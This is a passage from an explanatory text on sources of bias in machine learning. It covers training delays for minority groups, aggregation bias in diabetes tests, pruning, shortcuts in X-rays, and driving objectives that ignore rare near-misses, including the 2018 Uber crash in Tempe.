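R_c is half the strength of the genuine signal. R_s is half the strength of the shortcut multiplied by 2α − 1, where α is the share of examples on which the shortcut is right. If both signals have strength 1 and α is 0.95, the rates are 0.95 and 0.05, so the detector improves 19 times faster on people at crossings than on people elsewhere. If the shortcut is twice as strong as the genuine signal, the rates are 1.4 and −0.4, and the detector at first gets worse at finding people away from crossings. If α is 0.5, the two rates are equal. Balancing the data therefore removes this problem, at least at the start of training, but it does not remove the kind of problem that Bell and Sagun studied.

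The kind of amplification Bell and Sagun describe also has some theoretical support. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for the estimated and observed disparities in ridge regression, measured by squared error instead of accuracy. Joint training can widen the gap between equally large groups here too, and there may be a best penalty or training time for avoiding this. Some gaps remain however many parameters the model has. However, the formulas describe linear models, and Bell and Sagun found almost no effect from weight decay, the closest equivalent of the ridge penalty in their networks. The theory's best penalty is therefore a poor guide to setting one in practice.

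When one group is rare, the delay can be very long. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part. If the minority part is small enough, the parameters that suit the majority alone lie very close to those that suit everyone. Gradients are tiny there, so training takes many steps to move from the first to the second.

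One experiment measured this delay on pictures from two classes, with a minority of about 3 per cent. A ResNet-18 network was trained first on the majority alone, then on all the pictures. Its parameters took another 469 passes through the data to settle, on average, although they changed by only 0.6 per cent. A standard training run lasts a few hundred passes. The figure probably overstates the delay in ordinary training, where minority examples contribute from the start, and it doesn't show when accuracy on the minority becomes acceptable. But the delay also appeared with AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

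Engineers can track the rare group's validation loss separately and continue training until it levels off too. This requires knowing which examples belong to the group, and several widely used driving datasets do not record who is using a wheelchair. Longer training is also not always an option, because in private training each extra pass weakens the privacy guarantee.

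## Model: what the chosen form can and cannot represent

Some errors remain however long training runs, because no function of the chosen form gives the right answer for everybody. A designer chooses that form before training by deciding which inputs the model receives, how many parameters it has, and which parameters all groups share.

### One line for two groups

The simplest case of aggregation bias is a single straight line fitted to two groups that need different ones. Suppose the model is a line through the origin, f(x) = bx, and the inputs are centred on zero and equally spread in two groups. In group A the label equals x, so the true slope is 1. In group B it equals −x, so the true slope is −1. Least squares picks the slope that minimises Σᵢ (yᵢ − bxᵢ)², which is

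b = Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ xᵢ²

If a share p of the examples comes from group A, this equals p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. The table is for the case where x² averages 1.

| Share of A and B | Fitted slope | Slope error for A | Slope error for B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Balancing the data is a common remedy for representation bias, but here it produces a model that gives the same prediction for every input and is wrong for both groups. Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change the slope. Giving group B more weight only moves the slope closer to −1, which makes predictions better for B and worse for A.

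The model must receive group membership as an input, but that alone is not enough. Let g be 1 for people in group B and 0 for everyone else. Adding a term cg lets the model shift B's line up or down but not change its slope, and the best value of c is zero. Adding a term dgx lets the slope differ between groups, and training then gives b = 1 and d = −2, with no error. Even a huge network fails if it receives only x, because each x has two correct answers, one for each group, and with the 90 to 10 split the squared error is lowest at their weighted average, 0.8x.

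In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning*, Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues (2017) use almost the same example with yes-or-no labels. The most accurate linear classifier labels everyone in the majority correctly and everyone in the minority incorrectly. No single linear classifier does better than a coin flip on both groups, even if it receives group membership as an input. They define the "cost of coupling" as the most that sharing one model can add to the average loss, compared with the best separate models. When labels are 0 or 1, the cost of coupling is at least 1/4 for linear models and for decision trees of limited size. This is a worst case over all possible populations, so the added loss in any real population may be far smaller.

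### When a blood test means different things

Real groups rarely have opposite slopes, but the same measurement can still mean different things for different groups. For example, a health questionnaire item about a "red rash" is informative only for some skin colours (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022, *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*).

A better-studied case is haemoglobin A1c (HbA1c), the percentage of haemoglobin that has sugar attached. Doctors use it to diagnose and monitor diabetes because it reflects average blood sugar over the life of the red blood cells. Suresh and Guttag used it to illustrate aggregation bias in 2019. In 2021 they replaced it with tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which some apparently aggressive phrases were lyrics by a local rapper.

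In *Racial Differences in the Relationship of Glucose Concentrations and Hemoglobin A1c Levels*, Bergenstal, Gal and colleagues (2017) used continuous glucose monitors to follow 104 Black and 104 white people with type 1 diabetes for 12 weeks. At the same average glucose, HbA1c was 0.4 percentage points higher in the Black participants. A model could represent that difference by shifting the line that relates glucose to HbA1c for one group.

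According to *Ethnicity modifies the relation between fasting plasma glucose and HbA1c*, Malays and Indians in Singapore have lower HbA1c than Chinese people when fasting glucose is below about 5 mmol/l, and higher HbA1c above that level. Above 5 mmol/l, the difference grows as glucose rises, so a model needs different slopes to fit all three groups. At 7.0 mmol/l, the threshold for diagnosing diabetes, the difference is only about 0.2 percentage points.

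G6PD deficiency, a genetic condition, has a much larger effect. It shortens the life of red blood cells, which lowers HbA1c without lowering blood sugar. *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent* (Martin, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1 in 7 Black men and 1 in 63 Asian men in the UK carry a variant that causes it. Carriers' HbA1c was 0.9 percentage points lower than that of other men in the same ethnic groups, with almost no difference in glucose.

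Martin and colleagues tested the consequences with QDiabetes, a risk calculator included in the software that 58 per cent of GPs in England use. They invented two 40-year-old Black men, one a carrier and one not, with the same weight, smoking habits, family history and other risk factors. Without a blood test, the calculator estimated that both had a 48.6 per cent risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years. They then entered an HbA1c for each man that was typical of men with his carrier status who later developed the disease, 6.2 per cent for the non-carrier and 5.6 per cent for the carrier. The non-carrier's estimated risk rose to 71 per cent and the carrier's fell to 30 per cent.

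The extra input therefore made the calculator less accurate for carriers. Real carriers also received their diabetes diagnosis 4.1 years later on average, but the study included few of them and the plausible range is 0.6 to 7.7 years. In a separate American study, *HbA1c underperforms in identifying abnormal glucose tolerance*, the usual HbA1c threshold of 5.7 per cent missed every participant with both G6PD deficiency and abnormal blood sugar control.

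Adding race to the model would not solve this. If a designer subtracted 0.4 points from every Black patient's HbA1c to allow for the average difference, carriers' readings, which are already too low, would fall further. The useful input is carrier status, but fewer than 1 in 50 of the men with the deficiency had been diagnosed. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) makes a similar argument about lung function. Height, sex and age do not fully explain the differences between racial groups, and the paper recommends looking for more specific facts about individuals that do, instead of using race as a substitute.

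One could also call the HbA1c problem measurement bias, since the test records blood sugar differently in different people, as a pulse oximeter does with oxygen. The repair would then be to measure glucose directly. That could work, and so could the repair for aggregation bias, which is to give the model the missing information and a form that can use it.

### Separate models and small samples

If one model can't serve two groups, a designer can train a separate model for each. In *To Split or Not to Split*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020) prove that with unlimited data, splitting never harms any group's average performance. Splitting helps most when the groups have similar inputs but different correct answers, as in the two-slopes example. It helps little when the inputs look very different, because a flexible shared model can then treat the groups differently.

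With limited data, fitting a separate model to each group can increase the error for the smaller group. Suppose group A has 90 people and a true slope of 1, and group B has 10 people and a true slope of 0.8. The shared slope averages 0.98, which is 0.18 too high for B. If individual labels vary around the line with a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error of the shared slope for B is 0.18² + 1/100, or about 0.04. A slope estimated from B's 10 members alone has no bias, but its expected squared error is 1/10. At these proportions, the shared model is better for B until B has about 28 members. If B's true slope were −1, the shared slope would be off by 1.8, and a separate model would be far better even with 10 people.

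The evidence from hospitals is just as mixed. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) compared models with and without group data on six clinical datasets. In one example, a model screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Adding age and sex reduced training error from 20.4 to 19.4 per cent overall, but raised it from 19.3 to 21.9 per cent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 per cent for men under 30.

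An invented example from the same paper shows how extra information can make a model worse for one group. Twenty-five young men and 25 older women are ill, while 24 young women and 27 older men are healthy. A model without age or sex does best by classifying everyone as healthy, which gives 50 errors. A linear model with both can add points for being young and points for being female, but it has no term for being both, so it does best by classifying anyone who is young or female as ill. This cuts the errors to 24, all on young women, for whom the simpler model made no errors.

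Separate models for each combination of age and sex avoid this fault. On new patients in the sleep apnoea data, they had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for a single model with age and sex as inputs. But on a dataset of 7,797 patients grouped by age and HIV status, separate models improved the overall error rate by only 0.4 points over a model without group data, and left one group 23.3 points worse off. No technique was best across all six datasets.

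One intermediate option, from Dwork and colleagues, is to train a separate classifier for each group while supplementing small groups' data with data from the others. On 47 public datasets, this improved results much more often than it worsened them. However, the datasets had no suitable group labels, so the researchers used the first yes-or-no column instead. They also warn that some jurisdictions prohibit treating groups differently in this way for decisions such as hiring. The rules can be more permissive in medicine, and *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) recommends considering distinct models when a single one loses too much accuracy for some racial groups.

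### Who loses when a model shrinks

A model's capacity, roughly the range of functions it can represent, also affects whom it serves well. Engineers often reduce a chosen network's capacity so that it will run on a phone or in a car. One method is pruning, which sets many parameters to zero, usually those already closest to zero.

In the earlier gradient descent example, the parameter for people on foot had reached about 0.99 after seven steps, and the one for wheelchair users only 0.03. Pruning the smaller parameter at that point would remove everything the model had learned about wheelchair users but hardly change the average loss.

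In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested how removing parameters affects a network that classifies celebrities in photographs as blond or not. Blond women made up 14 per cent of the training pictures and blond men 0.85 per cent. Removing 95 per cent of the parameters lowered accuracy only from 94.73 to 93.39 per cent, but the rate at which the network wrongly classified people as blond rose by 49.54 per cent for men and 6.32 per cent for women.

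Those two figures are relative changes, and they look less dramatic as actual error rates. The post-pruning error rates below are calculated from the paper's relative changes.

| Error | Men, before and after pruning | Women, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Others wrongly called blond | 0.93% → 1.39% | 4.12% → 4.38% |
| Blond people missed | 62.7% → 67.9% | 19.1% → 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% | 7.15% → 8.91% |

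Blond men fared worst both before and after pruning, but pruning increased misses of blond people more among women than among men, in both relative and absolute terms. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The experiment shows that a small drop in accuracy can hide larger changes for some people, but it doesn't show that pruning always hurts the rarer group most.

Better pruning can avoid much of the damage. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, used the same collection of celebrity photographs but trained for longer and chose which parameters to remove across the whole network, instead of layer by layer. They removed 90 to 95 per cent of the parameters without a significant increase in bias, and average accuracy rose slightly. When they removed more than 95 per cent, bias increased for some groups.

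The study measured bias by how far a model exaggerates a link between a trait and a group. If men make up 60 per cent of the people with a trait but 70 per cent of those the model says have it, the exaggeration is 0.10. Even without pruning, the exaggeration depended heavily on what the network had to predict. A network trained to recognise only big noses exaggerated the link with being male by 0.11, while one trained on 40 traits at once exaggerated it by only 0.03. Sharing parameters between tasks therefore helped here, although sharing them between groups causes aggregation bias.

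Recent results on language and speech vary just as much. Huang and Fayek (2025), in *Less Is More?*, pruned three language models that summarise opinions and found that fairness depended strongly on the pruning method, with their own method preserving or improving fairness. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026), removing half the parameters of a speech recogniser more than doubled a performance gap between Black and Asian speakers. The paper suggests that the pruning method tends to remove parameters that serve rarer kinds of speech, but does not test this explanation. Quantisation, which keeps all the parameters but stores them less precisely, caused smaller shifts in the largest version of the recogniser.

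Compression can also reduce bias. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that a smaller model has less room to encode a speaker's sex or ethnicity, and may rely less on those traits. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) calls the overall effect an open question, although it cites two direct comparisons that found pruning riskier than quantisation. After compressing a model, an engineer has to measure the errors for each group again, because the original model's results no longer apply.

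### Shortcuts and race in chest X-rays

A model with high capacity can represent patterns nobody intended it to use. Some are shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label without causing it, like the zebra crossings in the earlier detector example. In medical images, a shortcut can be a sign of treatment, such as the tube doctors insert for a collapsed lung, or of who the patient is.

A model can encode a sensitive attribute even when that attribute is left out of the inputs. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning*, point out that a robot trained to navigate from recordings of people's movements could encode gender, even if no human could tell it from those recordings. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, describe research from 2022 in which networks identified patients' race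 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, though their developers had neither programmed nor expected them to.

A diagnostic model that can detect race may not use it, but an invented example shows what could happen if it did. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 30 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have a disease. A faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 40 per cent of ill patients and 20 per cent of the others. In group A, 120 ill and 140 healthy patients have the shadow, so a patient with the shadow has a 46 per cent chance of being ill. In group B, 40 ill and 180 healthy patients have it, so the chance is 18 per cent. A model that can tell the groups apart will learn both figures, and both are correct at that hospital.

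At a second hospital, 20 per cent of each group has the disease, and patients with the shadow have a 33 per cent risk in both groups. The model still predicts 18 per cent for those in group B. If doctors order further tests only when the predicted risk is above 25 per cent, they will miss every ill patient in group B whose only sign is the shadow. A model that couldn't distinguish the groups would have learned 33 per cent from the first hospital's pooled data, which is correct at the second hospital, although it was wrong for both groups at the first.

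The example favours removing group information because only the disease rates differ between the hospitals. Real hospitals also differ in their equipment, patients and labelling, so a correction that narrows the gap between groups at one hospital may not narrow it at another. Zeng and colleagues report that gaps in diagnostic accuracy between subgroups persist even when developers leave racial and ethnic categories out of the training data.

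Removing information such as race from a model can also have drawbacks. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* advises developers to check whether a model uses race as a proxy for non-medical influences on health, and what would happen if they removed it. If those influences affect a patient's risk, recording them directly would be better.

### Equal scores, different errors

For a given dataset and objective, many models are often about equally good overall. Researchers call such a task underspecified, because something else, such as a network's random starting values, determines which model training produces. Hooker and colleagues found a sign of this when they compared 30 full networks with 30 pruned ones. Removing 30 per cent of the parameters changed the networks' most common answer for 555 pictures, and removing 50 per cent changed it for 638, although average accuracy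 stayed the same in both cases.

The differences can affect some groups more than others. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) compares models that predict whether patients will stay in medication treatment for opioid addiction. The table shows the best-scoring type, which combines many small decision trees. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom the model flags.

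| Model | AUROC | False positives, white patients | False positives, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With race as an input | 0.689 | 30.1% | 56.9% |
| Without race | 0.688 | 31.9% | 47.5% |

The two models have nearly the same AUROC, but leaving out race reduces the gap in false-positive rates between the two groups from about 27 percentage points to 16, while the rate for white patients rises by less than two points. A clinic that cares about equal false-positive rates can choose the model without race and lose almost no overall performance, although it would still have a large gap to explain.

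These two models differ in their inputs, so the same study's neural networks are closer to a pure case of underspecification. Their AUROC varied by only about 0.0025, but their false-positive rate for Black patients varied by about 7 percentage points. The rate for white patients varied almost as much, possibly because the cut-off for flagging a patient moved for everyone. The gap between the groups may therefore have varied less than either rate.

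Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, conclude that choosing a type of model implicitly decides how it will treat different social groups. Different groups can also be given different models. Suriyakumar and colleagues predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, and compared a model without race and sex, a model with both, and a separate model for each group. Adding race and sex lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. The separate model for Black men had an error rate 15.6 points lower for them than the model without race and sex, so a hospital could use the separate model for Black men and another model for patients it works better for.

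Such choices require group labels and enough patients in each group. If a hospital picks the best of three models on a few dozen patients, that model may have scored highest by chance, and its measured advantage will probably shrink on new patients.

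## Objective: how rare harmful events go unpenalised

A driving system can have accurate data, a flexible model and a long training run and still handle a rare danger badly because of how its objective scores mistakes. For example, the objective may not score near-misses with pedestrians at all. It may score them, but with so little effect on the average that performance on routine driving determines which model is selected. Or near-misses may be so rare that the system can't learn to handle them, even though the objective counts them.

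### Near-misses that nothing scores

Suppose engineers train a model to judge from a few seconds of video whether a situation is dangerous. The label is 1 if a collision followed and 0 if not. A video of a car passing a child with 10 centimetres to spare is labelled 0, the same as a video of a car on an empty road. When the label is 0, the usual loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability of a collision. For the near-miss, the loss is 2.30 if p is 0.9 and 0.01 if p is 0.01, so training pushes the model towards treating the near-miss as safe.

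Enough data would partly correct this problem. If one in 100 such encounters ends in a collision, a model trained on many thousands of them can learn that the risk is about 1 per cent, far higher than on an empty road. But a dataset with ten such encounters has a 90 per cent chance of containing no collisions, in which case it provides no evidence that these encounters are dangerous.

Models that plan a car's path can have a similar fault. Engineers often train them to copy human drivers, using a loss that depends on the distance between the model's path and the driver's. Suppose a driver passed a pedestrian with 1 metre to spare. A planned path 0.5 metres further from the pedestrian, towards an empty verge, leaves a gap of 1.5 metres, while one 0.5 metres closer to the pedestrian leaves 0.5 metres. The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 in both cases.

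Researchers test path predictions with a similar measure, average displacement error. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) gives it as

(1/NT) Σₙ Σₜ ‖p̂ₙₜ − pₜ‖

Here p̂ₙₜ is the position at time step t in the n-th of N predicted paths, pₜ is the true position, and the double bars stand for the distance between them. The formula does not depend on who or what is nearby. *Measuring What Matters* notes that simple measures like this are often good enough where road users interact little, as on motorways.

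*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compares displacement errors with human judgements of whether a planned path added a threat. Among paths from a single planner, larger errors tended to go with more threats, but the link was weaker across planners, so a planner with a smaller average error may be no safer than another. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (2026) also counts how often the error exceeds a fixed tolerance, which can reveal large errors that an average hides. But this count alone does not distinguish between predicting that a pedestrian will wait when she steps out and predicting that she will step out when she waits, if the errors are equally large.

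The same omission occurs in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, to collect as much reward as possible. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) cites a dozen driving papers that use the simplest safety rule, a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Under this rule, a near-collision scores the same as careful driving, and a gentle bump receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Other papers in the review penalise near-collisions or short times to collision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a reward function neither rewards nor penalises any outcome its designers leave out.

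### Near-misses that routine driving outweighs

Now suppose the objective does score near-misses. In 1,000,000 recorded moments of driving, 10 are near-misses with pedestrians, and training can produce either of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on 999,990 routine moments | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Average loss on 10 near-misses | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Total loss on routine moments | 99,999 | 100,999 |
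| Total loss on near-misses | 40 | 5 |
| Average loss over all moments | 0.10004 | 0.10100 |

Training favours A, although A's loss on the near-misses, when harm is likely, is eight times B's. A's tiny advantage on each routine moment adds up to 1,000, while B's advantage on the near-misses adds up to only 35.

Ten times more data in the same proportions would contain 100 near-misses, but every total would also be ten times larger, so the averages would stay the same. Giving each near-miss a weight of w changes A's total to 99,999 + 40w and B's to 100,999 + 5w. B then has the lower total if 35w is more than 1,000, so any weight above about 29 changes the choice from A to B. A weight of 29 is modest if it is meant to reflect harm, since a mistake during a near-miss could kill someone.

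The example assumes that no available model does as well as A on routine moments and as well as B on near-misses. If one did, training would select it over both, even without extra weight on near-misses. Performance on near-misses suffers when limited capacity, early stopping or strong regularisation forces a trade-off between the two kinds of moment, so the model and the learning algorithm also affect how much harm an unsuitable objective does.

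Knox and colleagues found published reward functions in which the penalty for a crash is badly outweighed. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of these, they could compare the total reward for a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with the total for never leaving the parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a car stuck behind an obstacle keeps losing points for delay. If the car loses 1 point for each second and 100 for a collision, it scores higher by crashing into the obstacle than by waiting more than 100 seconds.

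Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward function tolerates. In a simplified version of their method, a successful trip scores 1, staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −c. Driving and staying parked are then equally good if the car completes c trips for every crash, which gives

distance per crash = (c + 0.5) × length of trip

For a 10 km trip and a c of 10, the reward function allows one crash every 105 km. c would have to be about 100,000 for the function to require a million kilometres between crashes. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

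One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it. All nine came from research published by 2021 and are poor evidence of how carmakers train current systems. One argument for low penalties is that a program that drives badly at first may get its best score by staying parked, and then it never learns to drive. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

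### Frequency without severity

Safety engineers usually define risk as how often something happens multiplied by how bad it is. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that ordinary training includes only the first of these. If P(s) is the share of moments of kind s, L(s) the average loss in them and S(s) the severity of an error, then

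average loss = Σₛ P(s) × L(s)

severity-weighted loss = Σₛ P(s) × S(s) × L(s)

Common situations appear more often in the data, so the data supply P(s). Standard losses give every example the same weight, which amounts to setting S(s) to 1 everywhere. Someone has to set any other value deliberately.

The loss measures how wrong an output is, whatever the error leads to. If a detector gives a person a confidence of 0.02, the loss is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, whether that person is on a distant pavement or directly in front of the car. Model A's loss was higher on near-misses (4.0) than on routine moments (0.1) because its outputs were more wrong on near-misses, not because near-misses are more dangerous.

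Abrecht and colleagues note that rare, severe events can affect safety as much as frequent, milder ones. For instance, one error with a severity of 10,000 matters as much as 10,000 errors with a severity of 1. Choosing these severities is partly a moral decision, and many engineers would understandably rather not make it. But without them, a missed pedestrian counts the same as a slightly late lane change whenever their losses are equal.

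### Near-misses too rare to learn from

Even a well-chosen weight on near-misses has no effect on a batch of examples that contains none. If one moment in a million is a near-miss and each batch holds 1,000 random moments, about one batch in 1,000 contains a near-miss. In the other 999, the gradient comes entirely from routine driving.

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, prove a theorem about how much this can hinder learning. Let Y be the gradient of one parameter on a randomly chosen example, μ its true average, and ρ the share of examples that are critical. An ordinary estimate of μ is the average of Y over n examples. Liu and Feng compare it with an estimate that replaces Y with zero for every routine example before averaging. Their first condition is that routine examples cancel out on average:

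E[Y × 1_routine] = 0

The symbol 1_routine equals 1 for a routine example and 0 for a critical one, and 1_critical is the reverse. Under this condition both estimates are correct on average, and the ordinary one has at least as much variance. To calculate how much more, Liu and Feng add an assumption:

E[Y² × 1_critical] = ρ × E[Y²]

This holds if squared gradients are, on average, as large for critical examples as for routine ones. The result is

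Var(ordinary estimate) ≥ (1/ρ) × Var(critical-only estimate)

The variance of the critical-only estimate, multiplied by n, is ρE[Y²] − μ². Since ρ is at most 1, this is no more than ρ(E[Y²] − μ²), which is ρ times the same quantity for the ordinary estimate.

Suppose that Y is randomly +1 or −1 for routine examples and always +1 for critical ones, and that ρ is one in a million. The true average μ is then 0.000001. The ordinary estimate has a typical error of 1/√n, so it takes a trillion examples to bring the error down to the size of μ. The critical-only estimate has a typical error of about 0.001/√n, so it takes only a million examples, of which one, on average, is critical.

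Liu and Feng describe both conditions as simplifications that need not hold exactly. In supervised training, they are unlikely to hold at the same time. The assumption about squared gradients is most plausible at the start, when the parameters are random, but the model then still has a lot to learn from routine driving, so the routine gradients don't cancel out. They may cancel out later, but by then the gradients are usually larger for critical examples that the model still handles badly. If the squared gradients of critical examples were 10,000 times the overall average, the guaranteed ratio of variances would fall from a million to 100. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect slow learning, but it doesn't reliably predict how slow the learning will be.

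Liu and Feng explain in a 2022 preprint that if the aim is to reduce a car's crash rate, the critical examples must include near-misses as well as crashes, because training needs both successes and failures to calculate the gradient correctly. The problem gets harder as the car gets safer, because there are fewer critical moments to learn from. Liu and Feng add that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, whereas the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to 1.

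Some of their remarks about the industry are out of date, though the theorem doesn't depend on them. The 2024 article states that no car able to drive itself without human backup, even in limited conditions, was commercially available, but companies now sell rides in driverless cars. The preprint also describes automated cars as much less safe than human drivers, but Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, found that automated cars were less likely to have accidents in most comparable situations.

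### Whether the data are at fault

Bias can arise even when the dataset is accurate. In the example of models A and B, 10 near-misses per million moments may be exactly the rate on the road. If so, the dataset does not contain too few near-misses, and more data of the same kind would not change which model is chosen. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about small social groups.

An engineer could still solve the problem by changing the data. With about 286 near-misses per million moments, models A and B would have the same average loss, and with more than that, training would choose B. But near-misses would then be about 29 times as common in the dataset as in real driving. Abrecht and colleagues call this "adjusted exposure", since the mix of examples takes severity into account. It is another way to give near-misses more weight, and someone still has to decide how much, because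 accurate driving records don't contain that number.

The objection is stronger when near-misses are too rare to learn from, because new examples add information that weighting cannot. Even then, Maghool and Ceravolo warn that larger datasets can't fully capture the rarest events.

Unpenalised near-misses are harder to classify. If "no collision" is supposed to mean "safe", the label is wrong for a near-miss, which is measurement bias. If the label only records whether the vehicle hit anything, it is correct, and the fault is that the objective scores only collisions.

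| Problem | Ten times more data, same proportions | More weight on near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Near-misses are labelled "no collision" | Helps only if it includes enough collisions | Pushes the model harder towards "no collision" |
| Routine moments outweigh them | No effect on the choice | Reverses the choice above a weight of about 29 |
| They are too rare to learn from | Helps by adding new examples | Adds no information |

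### Braking and false alarms in Tempe

People can make a similar trade-off when they design a system by hand. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software did.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
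|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
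| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ended, an alarm sounded and the system began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber designed the braking rule and no learning algorithm minimised it, but it determined which errors mattered more, as a training objective does. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it included this pause because false alarms could make the car perform unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

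If emergencies are rare, simply counting errors favours never braking hard. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 alarms are false. A car that brakes hard at every alarm makes 999 errors, while one that never brakes hard makes only one, but that error may kill someone.

The rule also did not account for the severity of a crash. If the car still couldn't avoid a collision within the limits after the one-second delay, it slowed down gradually and sounded an alarm. By design, it was not allowed to brake as hard as possible just to make a crash less severe, although a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a slower impact.

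Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking, which can cause rear-end crashes. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB's figures do not show how many of these followed hard braking. Uber also relied on the human operator as the main safeguard. But the system did not alert her when it began to suppress braking, and she was looking down while her phone streamed a television show.

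A better braking rule might not have been enough, because the system recognised the emergency late. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed, so it could not predict Herzberg's path correctly. Volvo, which made the car, simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded if Uber's system had not switched it off. Assuming ideal sensors, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

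After the crash, Uber changed the software to retain tracking histories and to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

### Collapsed lungs, treated and untreated

In healthcare, an average can give equal weight to patients who face very different dangers. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube visible on an X-ray. The condition is usually harmless once treated but can kill if left untreated.

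In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The collection's labels record whether a patient has a collapsed lung but not whether doctors have inserted a drain to treat it. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then recorded which patients in the test set had one.

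| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUROC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The network was worst at finding the people who most needed a diagnosis.

An ordinary objective can favour such a network for the same reason it favoured the pedestrian detector that missed every wheelchair user. Treated patients far outnumber untreated ones, and the objective penalises a miss equally for both groups.

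The study doesn't prove that the loss caused this gap, because it tested a finished network and did not retrain it with a different objective. Drains are also easier to see than the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, so a network can learn to rely on them instead. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found further evidence of this shortcut. A model's performance on collapsed lungs differed significantly between men and women, but not once the data were balanced for drains.

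The mix of X-rays in the data could therefore be to blame, and more images of untreated patients would probably help. But even if every label were correct, the loss would still penalise missing an untreated patient and missing a treated one equally. A hospital that wants early warnings could instead make "untreated collapsed lung" the label.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a network that detects hip fractures. It detected 98.1 per cent of fractures overall but only 90.0 per cent of subtle ones, which doctors are most likely to need help with. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the 90.0 per cent figure is uncertain.

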